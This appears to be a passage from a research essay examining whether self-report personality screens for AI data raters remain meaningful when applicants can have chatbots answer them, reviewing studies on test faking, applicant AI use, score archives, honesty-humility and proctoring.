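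Li and colleagues report that most of the models were more consistent with forced choice than with ratings, but the two indices aren't comparable because the one for forced choice can't go below 0.5, while the one for ratings can fall much lower. Li and colleagues also asked the models to describe themselves as AI systems, and a model that answers on behalf of an applicant may contradict itself less.

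*Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, a review of research on people, concludes that faking makes personality scores less useful for prediction, but not useless. It covers forced choice, warnings, reworded items and game-like tests, and finds that many of these methods have practical or statistical drawbacks.

### Scales meant to catch fakers

Some tests include an impression-management scale, a set of statements that sound virtuous but are true of few people. Hogrefe gives the example "I have never stolen anything". Psychologists treat a respondent who agrees with many such statements as a possible faker.

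But some people agree because they are unusually well behaved, or because they take the question to be about serious theft. Scores on these scales also rise with conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, so the scales partly measure the traits that employers want. According to Hogrefe, studies that used these scales to correct personality scores found that the corrected scores predicted job performance no better, and sometimes worse.

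The problem is worse when a firm screens for honesty. Bodroža and colleagues cite research that links honesty-humility to higher impression-management scores. A firm that rejected everyone with a high impression-management score would therefore lose some of the applicants with the best scores on its honesty test, and it couldn't tell which of them were actually honest.

An overclaiming questionnaire asks how familiar the respondent is with various people, places or things, some of which don't exist. Suppose a questionnaire lists 40 real items and 10 made-up ones, and an applicant claims to know 30 of the real ones and 4 of the made-up ones. In a simple scoring scheme, the 40% rate for made-up items measures overclaiming, and the gap between that and the 75% rate for real items measures knowledge.

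Asking about things that don't exist has the advantage that nobody can truthfully claim to know them, but people can misremember a name or confuse it with a similar one. Hogrefe notes that overclaiming scores are somewhat higher among people with greater cognitive ability, so employers who use these scores may turn away capable applicants.

Robie and colleagues included both kinds of check in their comparison of ChatGPT with working adults. They coached some of the adults, and ChatGPT in some runs, by telling them that the test contained checks for faking. The coaching hardly changed either group's impression-management scores, but it reduced ChatGPT's overclaiming. According to Hogrefe, ChatGPT and the adults then did not differ meaningfully.

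Those adults were faking too, so the result means that the overclaiming questionnaire could no longer separate a coached chatbot from an ordinary human faker, not that ChatGPT's answers looked honest. An employer might still catch both if the questionnaire worked well on people, but Hogrefe, which publishes personality tests, says none of these methods can establish with certainty that someone has faked. It recommends treating a suspicious result as a reason for caution and following it up with a retest, structured interview or reference check.

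## Job applicants' test scores before and after ChatGPT

These experiments showed that models could produce a good personality score when a researcher asked for one, but not whether people with something to gain use them this way on real tests. The closest evidence comes from employers, who have long had job applicants take personality and ability tests online. If many applicants had started using chatbots on these tests and the chatbots had helped, average scores should have risen after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

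### Three tests over four and a half years

In *Testing After ChatGPT* (2026), Dabdoub and Pool checked whether archived scores on two cognitive tests and one personality test rose after ChatGPT's release. The archive held scores from over a million applicants and covered the 27 months on either side of the release, according to Akhtar's *Can Candidates Use AI to Cheat on Assessments, and Does It Matter?* (2026). The changes were statistically significant but close to zero, and some scores rose while others fell. Dabdoub and Pool conclude that there is currently little evidence of large-scale score inflation.

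Statistical significance means very little in a sample this large. If 300,000 people took one of the tests, half before ChatGPT's release and half after, a difference of 0.007 standard deviations would be significant. That difference would move an average applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 50.3rd.

Comparing two periods can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because other things changed too. The earlier period began in 2020, during the pandemic, and the people looking for work then may have differed from those looking in 2024. If the later applicants were slightly weaker, that could have hidden a small gain from chatbots.

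Dabdoub and Pool analyzed scores by age. Younger people use chatbots more, so any gain from chatbots should have been larger among younger applicants, even if the applicant pool as a whole had become weaker or stronger. Akhtar reports that younger applicants showed no meaningful gains.

He also reports that the changes explained almost no variance in scores, but this is weaker evidence that scores stayed the same than the near-zero effect sizes are. If one applicant in five had gained a standard deviation, the average would have risen by 0.2 standard deviations, but when people took the test would still have explained only about 1% of the variance.

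Akhtar runs Deeper Signals, which sells personality tests, so he benefits if employers believe well-designed tests still work. He says Dabdoub and Pool attribute the stable scores to the design of the tests. The cognitive test had a time limit and the personality test showed one item at a time, so copying questions into a chatbot took a lot of effort.

Showing one item at a time may also have made a chatbot's answers less useful. GPT-4 gave much less flattering answers to single questions than to batches of 20. But an applicant who keeps pasting items into the same conversation gradually shows the model the whole test.

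### What applicants admit

In *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026) relied on applicants' own reports of AI use. Between July and September 2024, 5,675 people took a standard hiring assessment with cognitive and non-cognitive parts. Fewer than 3% reported using generative AI, but up to 19% reported using it in combination with tools such as search engines. The 19% is hard to interpret because it could include both people who had a chatbot answer the questions and people who mostly looked things up.

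A second study, of 3,356 applicants in the same months of 2025, found that reported use had risen. Canadian HR Reporter's *What’s an effective way to curb genAI use by job candidates?* puts the 2025 figure at over 23% and compares it with the 3% from 2024, which would be a very large rise in one year. But if the 23% includes people who combined AI with a search engine, it should be compared with the 19%, and the rise is small. In a forum post signed Chet R, Robie refers to a "20%+ surge", which fits the comparison with 3% better.

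The researchers also tested three warnings, which applicants saw before the assessment:

- The consequences warning prohibited outside help, including tools such as ChatGPT, and said that using it could lead to a further review of the answers.
- The educational warning said that everyone should have an equal chance to show their strengths and that AI gives an unfair advantage.
- The reasoning warning encouraged people to answer authentically, because honest answers would lead to a better match with the role.

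All three reduced reported use in 2024, and limited evidence suggested that the consequences warning worked best. The researchers therefore tested only that warning in 2025, when it cut reported use from over 23% to about 10%, according to Canadian HR Reporter. With more than 3,000 applicants, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the warning may have reduced admissions of chatbot use more than it reduced the use itself. Applicants who use AI after reading that it is prohibited have a good reason to deny it. In the 2023 summarisation experiment on Prolific, a direct request not to use AI reduced admissions far more than it reduced the classifier's estimate of actual use. Robie and colleagues had only self-reports, so they could not separate the two effects. The warning did not make applicants feel worse about the process, so an employer loses little by including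 it.

Applicants said they used AI mostly for difficult questions or confusing instructions, and less often to save time or reduce stress. This suggests that much of the use was in the cognitive part of the assessment, since personality items such as "I am always on time for work" are neither difficult nor confusing. The 23% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people had a chatbot answer the personality items.

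AI use had no systematic relationship with applicants' scores for potential job fit. The AI may not have helped, or it may have helped applicants who were struggling. If those applicants would have scored half a standard deviation below average without AI, and it raised their scores by that amount, their scores would look like everyone else's. Applicants who used AI because of stress scored slightly lower than the rest.

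Other surveys give higher figures for 2024. Gartner (2025) reports that 39% of 3,290 job candidates surveyed in late 2024 had used AI while applying. Of those, 29%, or about 11% of all the candidates, had used it to generate text for answers on an assessment. The higher figure is unsurprising because Gartner asked about the application process in general, while Robie and colleagues asked about one particular assessment. The phrase "generate text" also suggests written answers rather than ratings.

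CodeSignal (2026) says that the share of its supervised skills tests with signs of attempted cheating or fraud rose from 16% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. These figures include plagiarism and people taking tests for someone else, as well as AI use. Better detection could account for some of the increase, and CodeSignal sells the supervision that finds these cases.

### What an average can hide

Stable average scores are compatible with a fair amount of chatbot use. Let *p* be the share of applicants who use a chatbot, and *d* the average number of standard deviations by which it raises their scores. If nobody else's score changes, the average over all applicants rises by

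(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × *d* = *p* × *d*

If 3% of applicants gain a full standard deviation, the average rises by only 0.03. The table gives the rise for some other combinations:

| Share using a chatbot | Gain of 0.25 SD | Gain of 0.5 SD | Gain of 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

A full standard deviation is a large advantage for the few who get it, particularly if the employer only considers applicants above a certain score, even though most people would describe everything in the top row as near zero.

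Dabdoub and Pool's archive ends around February 2025, 27 months after ChatGPT's release and before the 2025 study in which over 23% of applicants reported using AI. Use was also probably lower at the start of those 27 months than at the end. If it grew steadily from zero to 3%, about 1.5% of applicants in that period would have used a chatbot, and a gain of one standard deviation for each of them would have raised the average score by 0.015 standard deviations. The archive is good evidence that chatbots had not inflated scores much by early 2025, but it can't rule out inflation since then.

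For the personality test, *d* may be close to zero even if many people use chatbots, because applicants already try to look good without one. Chatbot use raises the average only if the chatbot's answers score higher than the ones applicants would have given alone. In the earlier comparison by Robie, Phillips and colleagues, ChatGPT did not consistently outscore working adults who were trying to impress an employer. If this is also true of real applicants, a tenth of them could have a chatbot answer the personality test and the average would hardly change.

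Akhtar's article also cites Luke Treglown, a colleague at Deeper Signals, who thinks that a chatbot not told to aim for a particular profile tends to give a generic result with no strategic advantage. GPT-5's default conscientiousness score was higher than about 94% of people's, which seems to contradict him. But the people in that comparison were not all competing for a job, and the same score might be fairly ordinary among applicants.

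Unlike personality questions, cognitive test questions have right answers, so a chatbot that answers them correctly should raise the score of an applicant who can't. The stable cognitive scores are therefore better evidence than the stable personality scores that few applicants used chatbots successfully. The stable personality scores could mean either that few applicants used chatbots or that chatbots were no better than applicants at choosing favorable answers.

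A researcher could learn more from how much the scores vary. Suppose 10% of applicants submit chatbot answers that have the same average as everyone else's but vary only a fifth as much. The average stays the same, while the standard deviation falls from 1 to

√(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 0.2²) = √0.904 = 0.95

A fall of 5% would be easy to detect in a sample of hundreds of thousands. It could have other causes, and would be smaller if applicants gave their chatbots very different instructions.

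Even a clear rise in average scores would not show that a test had stopped working. Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, compare using a chatbot to being coached for a test, and treat the effect on average scores separately from the effect on how well the scores predict job performance. They argue that AI use can have good effects as well as bad ones. For instance, an applicant who asks a chatbot to explain a confusing instruction may get a score closer to their real ability. Such a benefit is harder to imagine for a personality test, where the chatbot has no information about the applicant unless they supply it.

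### An admissions test with written answers

Harwood, Roulin and Iqbal (2024), in *Anything you can do, I can do*, studied Casper, a situational judgement test that some professional degree programmes use for admission. The test describes difficult situations and asks respondents what they would do. The researchers compared the scores and wording of 107,805 applicants who took it before or after ChatGPT's release. The later applicants used slightly fewer words that the researchers classed as authentic. Their scores were no different overall, but slightly higher when the researchers compared answers of the same length.

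Acuity Insights' *Does ChatGPT Have Any Impact on Casper?* also reports that the data covered June 2022 to May 2023 and that scores tended to fall over that period. These results are consistent if the later answers were shorter and short answers usually score lower. But the study covers only about six months after ChatGPT's release, when many applicants had probably never tried it. Acuity Insights owns the test and supported the research, although it describes the investigation as independent.

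In a second study, Harwood and colleagues had 138 people from Prolific take a mock version of the test. One group had to use ChatGPT, another could use other online resources, and a third had no help. The ChatGPT group scored 0.27 points higher on a nine-point scale. With about 46 people per group, comparing two groups would miss a true gain of half a standard deviation about a third of the time, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit.

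Participants said the time limit and the block on copying and pasting made ChatGPT extremely difficult to use. The small gain may therefore reflect these conditions more than the quality of ChatGPT's answers. GPTZero was of little help to the researchers, and it wrongly flagged many answers in both studies.

### How far applicants resemble crowdworkers

The mock Casper test is the closest link between the research on applicants and the research on crowdworkers, but its participants were not competing for a place on a degree course. A rater who takes a character screen has more to gain, and in this respect is closer to a job applicant than to a typical survey participant. The European Outlier workers earned over 1,000 euros a month on average, so passing an entry test can be worth far more than the dollar or two that a survey pays. The 1% rate in the ChatGPT histories comes mostly from work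 where a flattering answer earned nothing extra, so it could easily be too low for a character screen.

Crowdworkers usually risk less from a misleading score than job applicants do. Applicants give their names, and most will meet someone from the company who may notice that their abilities don't match their test results. Requesters on Prolific know workers only by an identifier. Labelling firms check identities and sometimes hold interviews, but people sell and share verified accounts, so the firm may never deal with the person who took the test.

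Crowdworkers also get more practice. The workers who donated their ChatGPT histories averaged 1,747 submissions, and many of these workers have presumably filled in personality questionnaires before, since psychologists recruit heavily on Prolific. Someone who takes such tests often has more reason to work out a good prompt. Spending 30 minutes on a prompt would be a poor use of time for a single 12-minute questionnaire, but over ten tests it would add only three minutes to each.

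Raters are probably better at using chatbots than the average applicant, because their job is often to compare chatbots' answers. A trainer like Alice, who knows how to disguise ChatGPT's writing, would have little trouble with a list of statements to rate. The applicants in the archives will have included people of all ages and occupations, many of whom may rarely have used a chatbot.

Raters taking a character screen are less accountable, more practised and more skilled than applicants to most other jobs, which are reasons to expect them to use chatbots more, or at least more skilfully. But nobody seems to have measured this, and raters who enjoy the work or take pride in it may be as honest as anyone else.

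The test's design could matter as much as who takes it. The employers' personality test showed its items one at a time, and Casper had a time limit and blocked pasting. If a labelling firm puts all 60 statements of the HEXACO–60 on one web page with no time limit, an applicant can copy the whole test at once.

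## What a rater's character score means when a model may have answered

An AI developer might want raters of good character because honest raters should be less likely to have a chatbot do their work, and altruistic raters may be better at noticing when an answer could hurt someone. But a self-report inventory describes the rater only if the rater answered it themselves.

### A screen that nobody seems to use yet

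No published scheme seems to select raters for honesty, altruism or any other character trait, although a labelling firm could use one privately. The selection methods that developers have described test skill or agreement. For InstructGPT, OpenAI compared candidates' judgments with those of its own staff. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, reports that in 2022 Anthropic instead chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with a model. Anthropic did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

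Anthropic's researchers expected good writers to be better judges of which answers were helpful or harmless, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). That is a guess about people, like the guess that a kind person will judge harm well, although the researchers could at least read what the candidates had written.

Other researchers have measured raters' character to explain their labels rather than to screen them. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) describes an earlier study in which 184 people rated how offensive and racist tweets were and completed questionnaires on seven attitudes, including empathy and altruism. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a collection of hate speech with moral labels, includes its annotators' Big Five scores and suggests further research on how such characteristics affect the labels.

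The nearest published idea comes from *Vertical Moral Growth*, which proposes giving more weight to feedback that reflects a higher stage of moral development on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, where stage 6 means reasoning from universal ethical principles. The researchers tried the idea by training GPT-4o on 50 moral dilemmas that experts had checked, but they did not use it to select raters.

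There is decent evidence that the choice of raters matters. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. But inconsistency is not a character flaw, since a kind, honest person may well have no settled opinion about a strange prompt.

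A rater's character also matters more for some labels than for others. DeepMind asked its raters whether an answer broke particular rules, such as one against offering financial advice. A selfish rater who pays attention should be able to judge that as well as a generous one.

### Whose answers the score describes

The case against screening raters by self-report can be put in three steps:

1. A personality score is evidence about whoever produced the answers.
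2. A language model may have produced an applicant's answers.
3. A high score may therefore tell the firm nothing about the applicant.

Step 1 is nearly right, but "produced" covers several situations. A worker whose first language is Portuguese might ask a chatbot what "I wouldn't use flattery to get a raise" means, then choose a rating alone. The score still describes the worker, probably better than it would have without help, since someone who misses the "n't" will give the opposite of the answer they intended. A firm that rejected everyone who opened a chatbot during the test would lose this applicant.

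When a worker asks a chatbot to translate a test statement, it may add, without being asked, that most employers like to see agreement with that statement. If this leads the worker to change their answer from a 3 to a 4, the score partly reflects the chatbot's advice.

A worker might also describe themselves to the chatbot and ask it to fill in the ratings to match. The score could still be informative if the description was honest, because the information comes from the worker.

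The argument applies fully to a worker who pastes the items into a model and copies its answers. Even then, the score is poor evidence about the model, because its answers change with the prompt and the number of questions it is given at once.

A score reflects the worker less when the answers are copied from a chatbot than when the worker exaggerates. Suppose one applicant's honest score would be 2.5 and another's 4.0, and both exaggerate by 0.8. They score 3.3 and 4.8, so the firm still ranks them correctly. If both paste the test into the same chatbot, they might score 4.3 and 4.2, and their order is a matter of chance. People exaggerate by different amounts, so exaggeration also makes the ranking less accurate, but it rarely makes it meaningless.

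The second step is hard to dispute. Chatbots can complete such inventories, usually with flattering results, and more than half of the assisted submissions in workers' ChatGPT histories involved opinions or other personal answers. The ratings alone don't show whether a worker or a chatbot chose them.

A score still has some value even if a model could have produced it, just as reference letters still have some value even though some people forge them. To judge how much, the firm needs to know how likely it is that a model answered for an applicant who passed. That probability can be much higher than the probability for applicants in general.

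### From a tenth of applicants to a third of those who pass

Suppose that 20% of unaided applicants pass the screen and 90% of those who have a model answer it do. Both pass rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works. If *c* is the share of applicants who use a model, their share among those who pass is

0.9 × *c* / (0.9 × *c* + 0.2 × (1 − *c*))

With 1,000 applicants and *c* = 10%, a model answers for 100 people, and 90 of them pass. Of the other 900, 180 pass. The firm hires from a pool of 270 people who passed as honest, and a model produced the scores for a third of them.

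The result is very sensitive to how much a model helps:

| Applicants using a model | Share of those who pass, if 90% of aided applicants pass | If 40% pass | If 20% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 33% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% | 66% | 46% | 30% |

In the last column a model gives no advantage, so the screen doesn't change the share of aided applicants. This column may be more realistic than it looks, because unaided applicants also try to look good, and ChatGPT did not consistently outscore working adults who were faking their answers for a job.

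The 90% and 20% would be reasonable if unaided applicants answered honestly. Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller (2023), in *HEXACO, the Dark Triad, and Chat GPT*, gave the 100-item HEXACO inventory to 283 students when nothing depended on the result. The students' honesty-humility scores averaged 3.53, with a standard deviation of 0.60. If the scores follow a bell curve, a pass mark of 4.0 would admit about 22% of them. Nobody seems to have published a current model's honesty-humility score, but if it resembled GPT-5's agreeableness score (an average of 4.27 and a standard deviation of 0.18), the model would pass about 93% of the time.

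Raising the pass mark to 4.5 would admit about 5% of the students and 10% of the model's attempts. Because a model's scores vary so little, a small increase in the pass mark can make a model that nearly always passed nearly always fail. A higher pass mark wouldn't protect a firm for long, since an applicant can ask the model for higher-scoring answers.

### Do less honest people use chatbots more?

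So far the calculation assumes that applicants who use a model are no different from anyone else. If less honest people are more likely to use a model against the rules, the screen favors the people it was supposed to keep out, which is worse than letting people in at random.

Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller tested a version of this in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release. Students at an Austrian university read a short ChatGPT text about inflation and then learned that using such text without acknowledgement counts as misconduct. They rated how willing they would be to do it and said what percentage of a seminar paper they could imagine taking from a chatbot. The average percentage was 18.5%. Students with higher honesty-humility scores tended to score lower on the two measures combined (r = −.27).

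Honesty-humility has four facets, and most of its link with the intention to cheat came from fairness, which *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* describes as the tendency to avoid fraud and corruption. Fairness correlated with that intention at −.32. Honesty-humility as a whole still correlated with it at −.26 after the researchers held opinions of the quality of the chatbot's writing constant, so the link doesn't seem to come from honest students thinking less of that writing.

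Honesty-humility was also the only trait with a significant weight when the researchers put all six HEXACO traits into one regression with narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a systematic review, wrongly says that narcissism and psychopathy remained significant after controlling for the HEXACO traits. The figures it gives come from the analysis that controlled only for the perceived quality of the text. The review found just one other study of dark traits and cheating with AI.

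*Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad* (Liang, Mao and Reiss, 2025) asked about past behaviour instead of intentions. The study gave the HEXACO-60 to 864 Chinese university students, who also reported how often they had misused AI in five ways, including using it to answer exams where it was not allowed. Honesty-humility correlated with misconduct at −.38, the strongest correlation of any trait.

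This paper's table of correlations lists neuroticism, which the HEXACO model doesn't have, where conscientiousness should be, and the text reports that correlation with the wrong sign. The paper also states that personality and attitudes together explain about 50% of the variation in misconduct, but its own correlations imply a figure closer to 31%. These mistakes don't change the −.38, but they make the paper harder to trust on details.

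*A configurational exploration of how personality traits influence GAI academic misconduct behaviors* (2026) examined combinations of traits instead of single correlations and reached a similar conclusion. Honesty-humility and conscientiousness were present in the combinations associated with low misconduct and absent from those associated with high misconduct.

Both student surveys are weakened by having the same person report the trait and the cheating. Someone who wants to look good will claim to be honest and also deny misusing AI. If the desire to look good accounted for a quarter of the variation in each answer and nothing else connected them, the answers would correlate at −.25, which is close to the Austrian result. Liang and colleagues checked for social desirability in a separate sample, where it was unrelated to attitudes towards AI and to ordinary use of it. But people have little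 reason to hide ordinary use, so the check provides little evidence about misconduct.

The link between lower honesty-humility and AI misuse is probably at least partly real. Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller cite a meta-analysis in which people with lower honesty-humility lied, cheated and stole more. A correlation of about −.3 therefore seems a reasonable working estimate for AI misuse, though the true correlation among raters could easily be weaker.

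One reason to expect a weaker link is that people's situation, as well as their character, affects whether they cheat. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people could have an AI system report die rolls for money. Some had to tell the system exactly what number to report for each roll. Others only chose a point on a scale between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, and they cheated more. An applicant who asks a chatbot to "help me do well on this test" is in much the same position, because the instruction is vague and they never have to make up a false answer themselves. If many fairly honest people will do this, chatbot users will differ less from everyone else in honesty.

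The test's instructions matter too. The students knew they would be breaking a rule. If a firm's questionnaire doesn't mention AI, an applicant may see no harm in asking a chatbot, so using one reveals little about their honesty.

### What the screen gains after both effects

We can combine the pass rates with the link between honesty and chatbot use. We assume that unaided scores correlate with actual honesty at .5, close to the .54 correlation between students' self-ratings and their acquaintances' ratings. The top 20% of a bell curve average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so people who pass unaided would be 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 standard deviations more honest than the average unaided applicant. If 30% of applicants use a model and the inclination to use one correlates with honesty at −.3, users average 0.35 standard deviations below the mean honesty of all applicants, and non-users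 average 0.15 above it.

The table shows how much more honest the people who pass would be than the average applicant, in standard deviations, again assuming pass rates of 20% and 90%.

| Applicants using a model | Honesty unrelated to chatbot use | Correlation of −.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.06 |

At 1% the firm loses almost nothing. At 10% the screen still helps, although in the right-hand column it has lost more than half its value. At 30% it has lost nearly all its value, but it still doesn't favour dishonest applicants on balance.

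The screen would select the wrong people if unaided scores were also less accurate, as they may be when people exaggerate to get a job. If those scores correlated with honesty at .3 instead of .5, the 0.06 would become −0.03, and the firm would do slightly better by picking raters at random. This is therefore a realistic worry only if chatbot use is common, a model gives a large advantage and unaided scores are poor measures of honesty. With less use or a smaller advantage, the screen is only weaker than it looks.

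### Who takes the test and who does the labelling

Even a perfectly honest score describes the worker on the day of the test. A model may do the labelling later, which gives four combinations:

| | The worker does the labelling | A model does the labelling |
|---|---|---|
| The worker answered the test | The score describes the person whose judgments the developer buys | The score is accurate, but that person's judgment is missing from the data |
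| A model answered the test | The judgments are human, but the firm knows nothing about the person's character | Neither the score nor the labels come from the worker |

The firm paid for only the top-left cell. The top-right cell is the easiest to overlook, because nothing went wrong with the test. Carol, the AI trainer who began by asking a model to check her work, might well have answered a questionnaire honestly when she started. An altruistic rater could even use a chatbot out of concern for quality, if they believed it judged better than they did.

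The bottom left is probably less harmful than the top right. In the bottom left, the developer wanted a certain kind of person and doesn't know what kind it got, but the labels still contain a human's preferences. In the top right, the developer has recruited a trustworthy person, but the training data contains a chatbot's preferences.

When a model did both the test and the annotation work (bottom right), the score doesn't usefully describe the model that did the labelling. The worker may have used a different model for the test, and a model that rates itself as considerate doesn't necessarily prefer considerate answers.

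These combinations are probably not independent, because someone who has a chatbot take the test seems more likely to have it do the job too. In the ChatGPT histories, assistance was heavily concentrated among a few workers. Sehgal and colleagues also found that the odds that a submission was assisted roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in daily ChatGPT use.

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 applicants have a model take the test, which is meant to select honest raters. Suppose also that 60% of them would use a model for labelling, compared with 10% of the other applicants. If the firm hired at random, 15% of its raters would use a model for labelling (60 + 90 = 150 of the 1,000). If it hired only those who passed, it would have 90 people who used a model on the test and 180 who didn't. Of these 270, 54 + 18 = 72 would use a model for labelling, or 27%, nearly double the share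 under random hiring.

With the same numbers, the screen could succeed if nobody could use a model on the test. The 100 would then have to pass on their own answers, and at a pass rate of 20% the share would return to 15%. If people who score high are also more likely to do their own work, the share would be lower still.

### People faked before chatbots

A defender of personality tests could reply that applicants misrepresented themselves before language models existed. Hogrefe, the test publisher, cites 2011 research finding that about 30–50% of applicants have done so at some point in a hiring process. In one survey, 32% admitted exaggerating their good traits on questionnaires and 15% giving outright false answers. Employers kept using the tests because the scores still predicted something about how people worked.

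How much faking harms prediction is disputed. Hogrefe says that faked scores undermine validity, but the experimental evidence is less clear. *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests* (Huber, Kuncel and colleagues, 2021) compared a subtle incentive to fake with the explicit instructions to fake that most experiments use. It also compared ordinary ratings with forced choice, and included an easier and a harder version of the same forced-choice test.

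With ordinary ratings, the results suggested that faking made scores better at predicting an outcome, such as a supervisor's assessment (criterion-related validity), but worse at measuring the trait they are supposed to measure (construct validity). Both can happen if faking well takes a skill that also helps with the outcome, such as knowing what an employer wants.

When the job is rating AI output, an applicant who can tell what a firm wants to hear about bribes may also be able to tell which label the firm would prefer. Their faked score would then predict agreement with the firm's staff, and the firm could conclude that its honesty test works when the test had actually measured skill at guessing what the firm wants. That may not matter to a firm that only wants agreement, but it misleads one that wants people who will be honest when no one is looking.

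The score loses even this accidental usefulness when a chatbot works out the desired answers, because it no longer reflects a skill the applicant would bring to the job. The applicant has shown only that they can paste in answers, which may indicate how they would do the job but isn't what the firm hoped to learn.

Forced-choice scales greatly reduced score inflation in Huber and colleagues' study, but people seemed to fake selectively on the traits that mattered for work. When people faked, these scales kept no more validity than ordinary ones. A lower average score is therefore weak evidence that a test has become more informative.

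The validity that remains can also be falsely reassuring, because it is an average over all applicants. Suppose a test's scores correlate with some outcome at .20, and 10% of applicants submit chatbot answers that have nothing to do with it. If the chatbot's scores have the same mean and spread as everyone else's, the correlation falls only to .9 × .20 = .18, which few firms would notice. If the chatbot's answers are better than most people's, applicants who used it will make up a much larger share of the people hired than of the people tested. To see how well the test selects people, a firm would need to look at how those who passed turned out, because a correlation across the whole pool doesn't show this.

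### Measured use is low

The other reply is that the problem is rare, since ChatGPT supplied answers in only about 1% of Prolific submissions. At that rate, even a model that passes 90% of the time would account for only 4% of successful applicants. A screen with 4% bad scores would be better than most personnel selection methods.

This reply is strong for ordinary submissions but weaker for a character screen, because an applicant for months of paid work has much more to gain from a flattering answer than someone filling in a survey does.

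Figures from hiring are higher but harder to interpret. Up to 19% of applicants reported combining AI with tools such as search engines, and Hogrefe cites surveys in which 29–38% of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI to help complete recruitment assessments. Those respondents were saying what they might do, and many who say "somewhat likely" never will. The surveys also don't separate personality questions from other questions.

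The share of applicants who use a model to answer a paid character screen is probably between 1% and 30%, though 30% may be realistic if they can paste in the whole test at once and the job is worth a lot to them. A plausible guess is about 10%, but nobody appears to have measured it. At that rate, the screen would still select people who are somewhat more honest on average, but the firm would have little reason to trust any one applicant's score.

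The same inventory would be more trustworthy if nobody's job depended on it. A developer could ask raters it had already hired to fill one in, promise that the scores would not affect their work, and record them next to the labels, as *MFTCXplain* did. The developer could then check whether honest or altruistic raters prefer different answers before deciding whether to select for those traits. Some raters would still give answers that make them look good, out of habit or distrust, and a few would paste the questions into a chatbot to save time.

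## Screening raters by conduct, interviews and supervised tests

A firm could watch applicants fill in the screening questionnaire rather than let them do it alone. It could also interview them, ask people who know them, or look at how they behave when nobody seems to be checking. Most of these methods vet raters only at admission and don't check their later labelling.

### Watching the applicant take the test

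Supervision, which test publishers call proctoring, means somebody watches the applicant in person or through a webcam. It can establish who chose the ratings, but it doesn't make the ratings honest. *Influence of Proctored Remote Versus Onsite Assessment on Candidate Scores* (Campion, Campion and Strah, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on ability tests when unsupervised. Personality scores tended to be about the same either way, at least before language models, presumably because people need no help to exaggerate. Supervision would therefore work better with a forced-choice test.

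A firm can save money by having applicants take the test at home and supervising a retest only for those who pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 270 passed, 90 of them with a model's answers. If the test takes 12 minutes and a supervisor watches one person at a time, retesting the 270 takes 54 hours, while supervising all 1,000 would take 200 hours. At a pass rate of 20%, about 18 of the 90 would pass on their own answers. More would pass if some of them remembered what the model had chosen.

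Campion and colleagues compared 902 job candidates who took ability tests, case exercises and interviews remotely, while staff watched by camera, with 891 who took them on site. The remote group did better in the interviews and equally well on the tests and exercises, and the two groups found the process equally fair. Live remote supervision therefore seems workable, although the study didn't include a personality test. They also cite an older Mechanical Turk experiment in which supervision reduced cheating but workers disliked it, perhaps because the instructions stressed that its purpose was to stop cheating.

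Scherrer, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, used webcams to record Prolific workers in Germany taking an intelligence test that lasted over two hours. They saw cheating in 4% of the 74 people they recorded, mostly note-taking or photographing the screen. Overall, those 74 scored about the same as 75 others who had agreed to be recorded but were not. The fee was fixed, so cheating earned nothing extra.

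The webcam did not record the screen, so it could easily have missed a chatbot in another window. Scherrer and colleagues did not capture the screen, for technical reasons and because participants might not accept it. A firm that wants to rule out chatbots has to ask for screen capture, which is more intrusive, often on a worker's personal computer at home.

Some honest workers will refuse to be recorded on video, but there is little sign that those who refuse are worse workers. Scherrer and colleagues also tested 77 people who had told Prolific that they did not accept video recording. These people did worse than the recorded group on only one of four abilities, divergent thinking, and that difference was barely significant.

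Even a fully supervised personality questionnaire may predict little about how well someone will do the job. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* cites a 1965 review that found little evidence that personality measures predicted job performance. The Big Five model made such tests more widely accepted in the 1990s, but they are still disputed.

### Interviews by people and by chatbots

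An interviewer can ask for details that an applicant hasn't prepared, such as what they did the last time they disagreed with a project's guidelines. But applicants can now use AI in interviews too. Campion and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT considerably raised scores in interviews where candidates record answers to set questions. *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* (2026), from the human resources association SHRM, describes tools that generate answers during a live call. An applicant who pauses before each answer may be reading from such a tool or translating in their head.

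A chatbot can also conduct the interview. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (Dukanovic and Krpan, 2025) studied 159 people in Serbia and Montenegro, including 45 applicants for two jobs at a bank and 114 professionals with no job at stake. Everyone filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, then typed answers to at least 15 open questions from a chatbot. Each question covered one part of a trait, such as organisation for conscientiousness, and the chatbot scored the answer.

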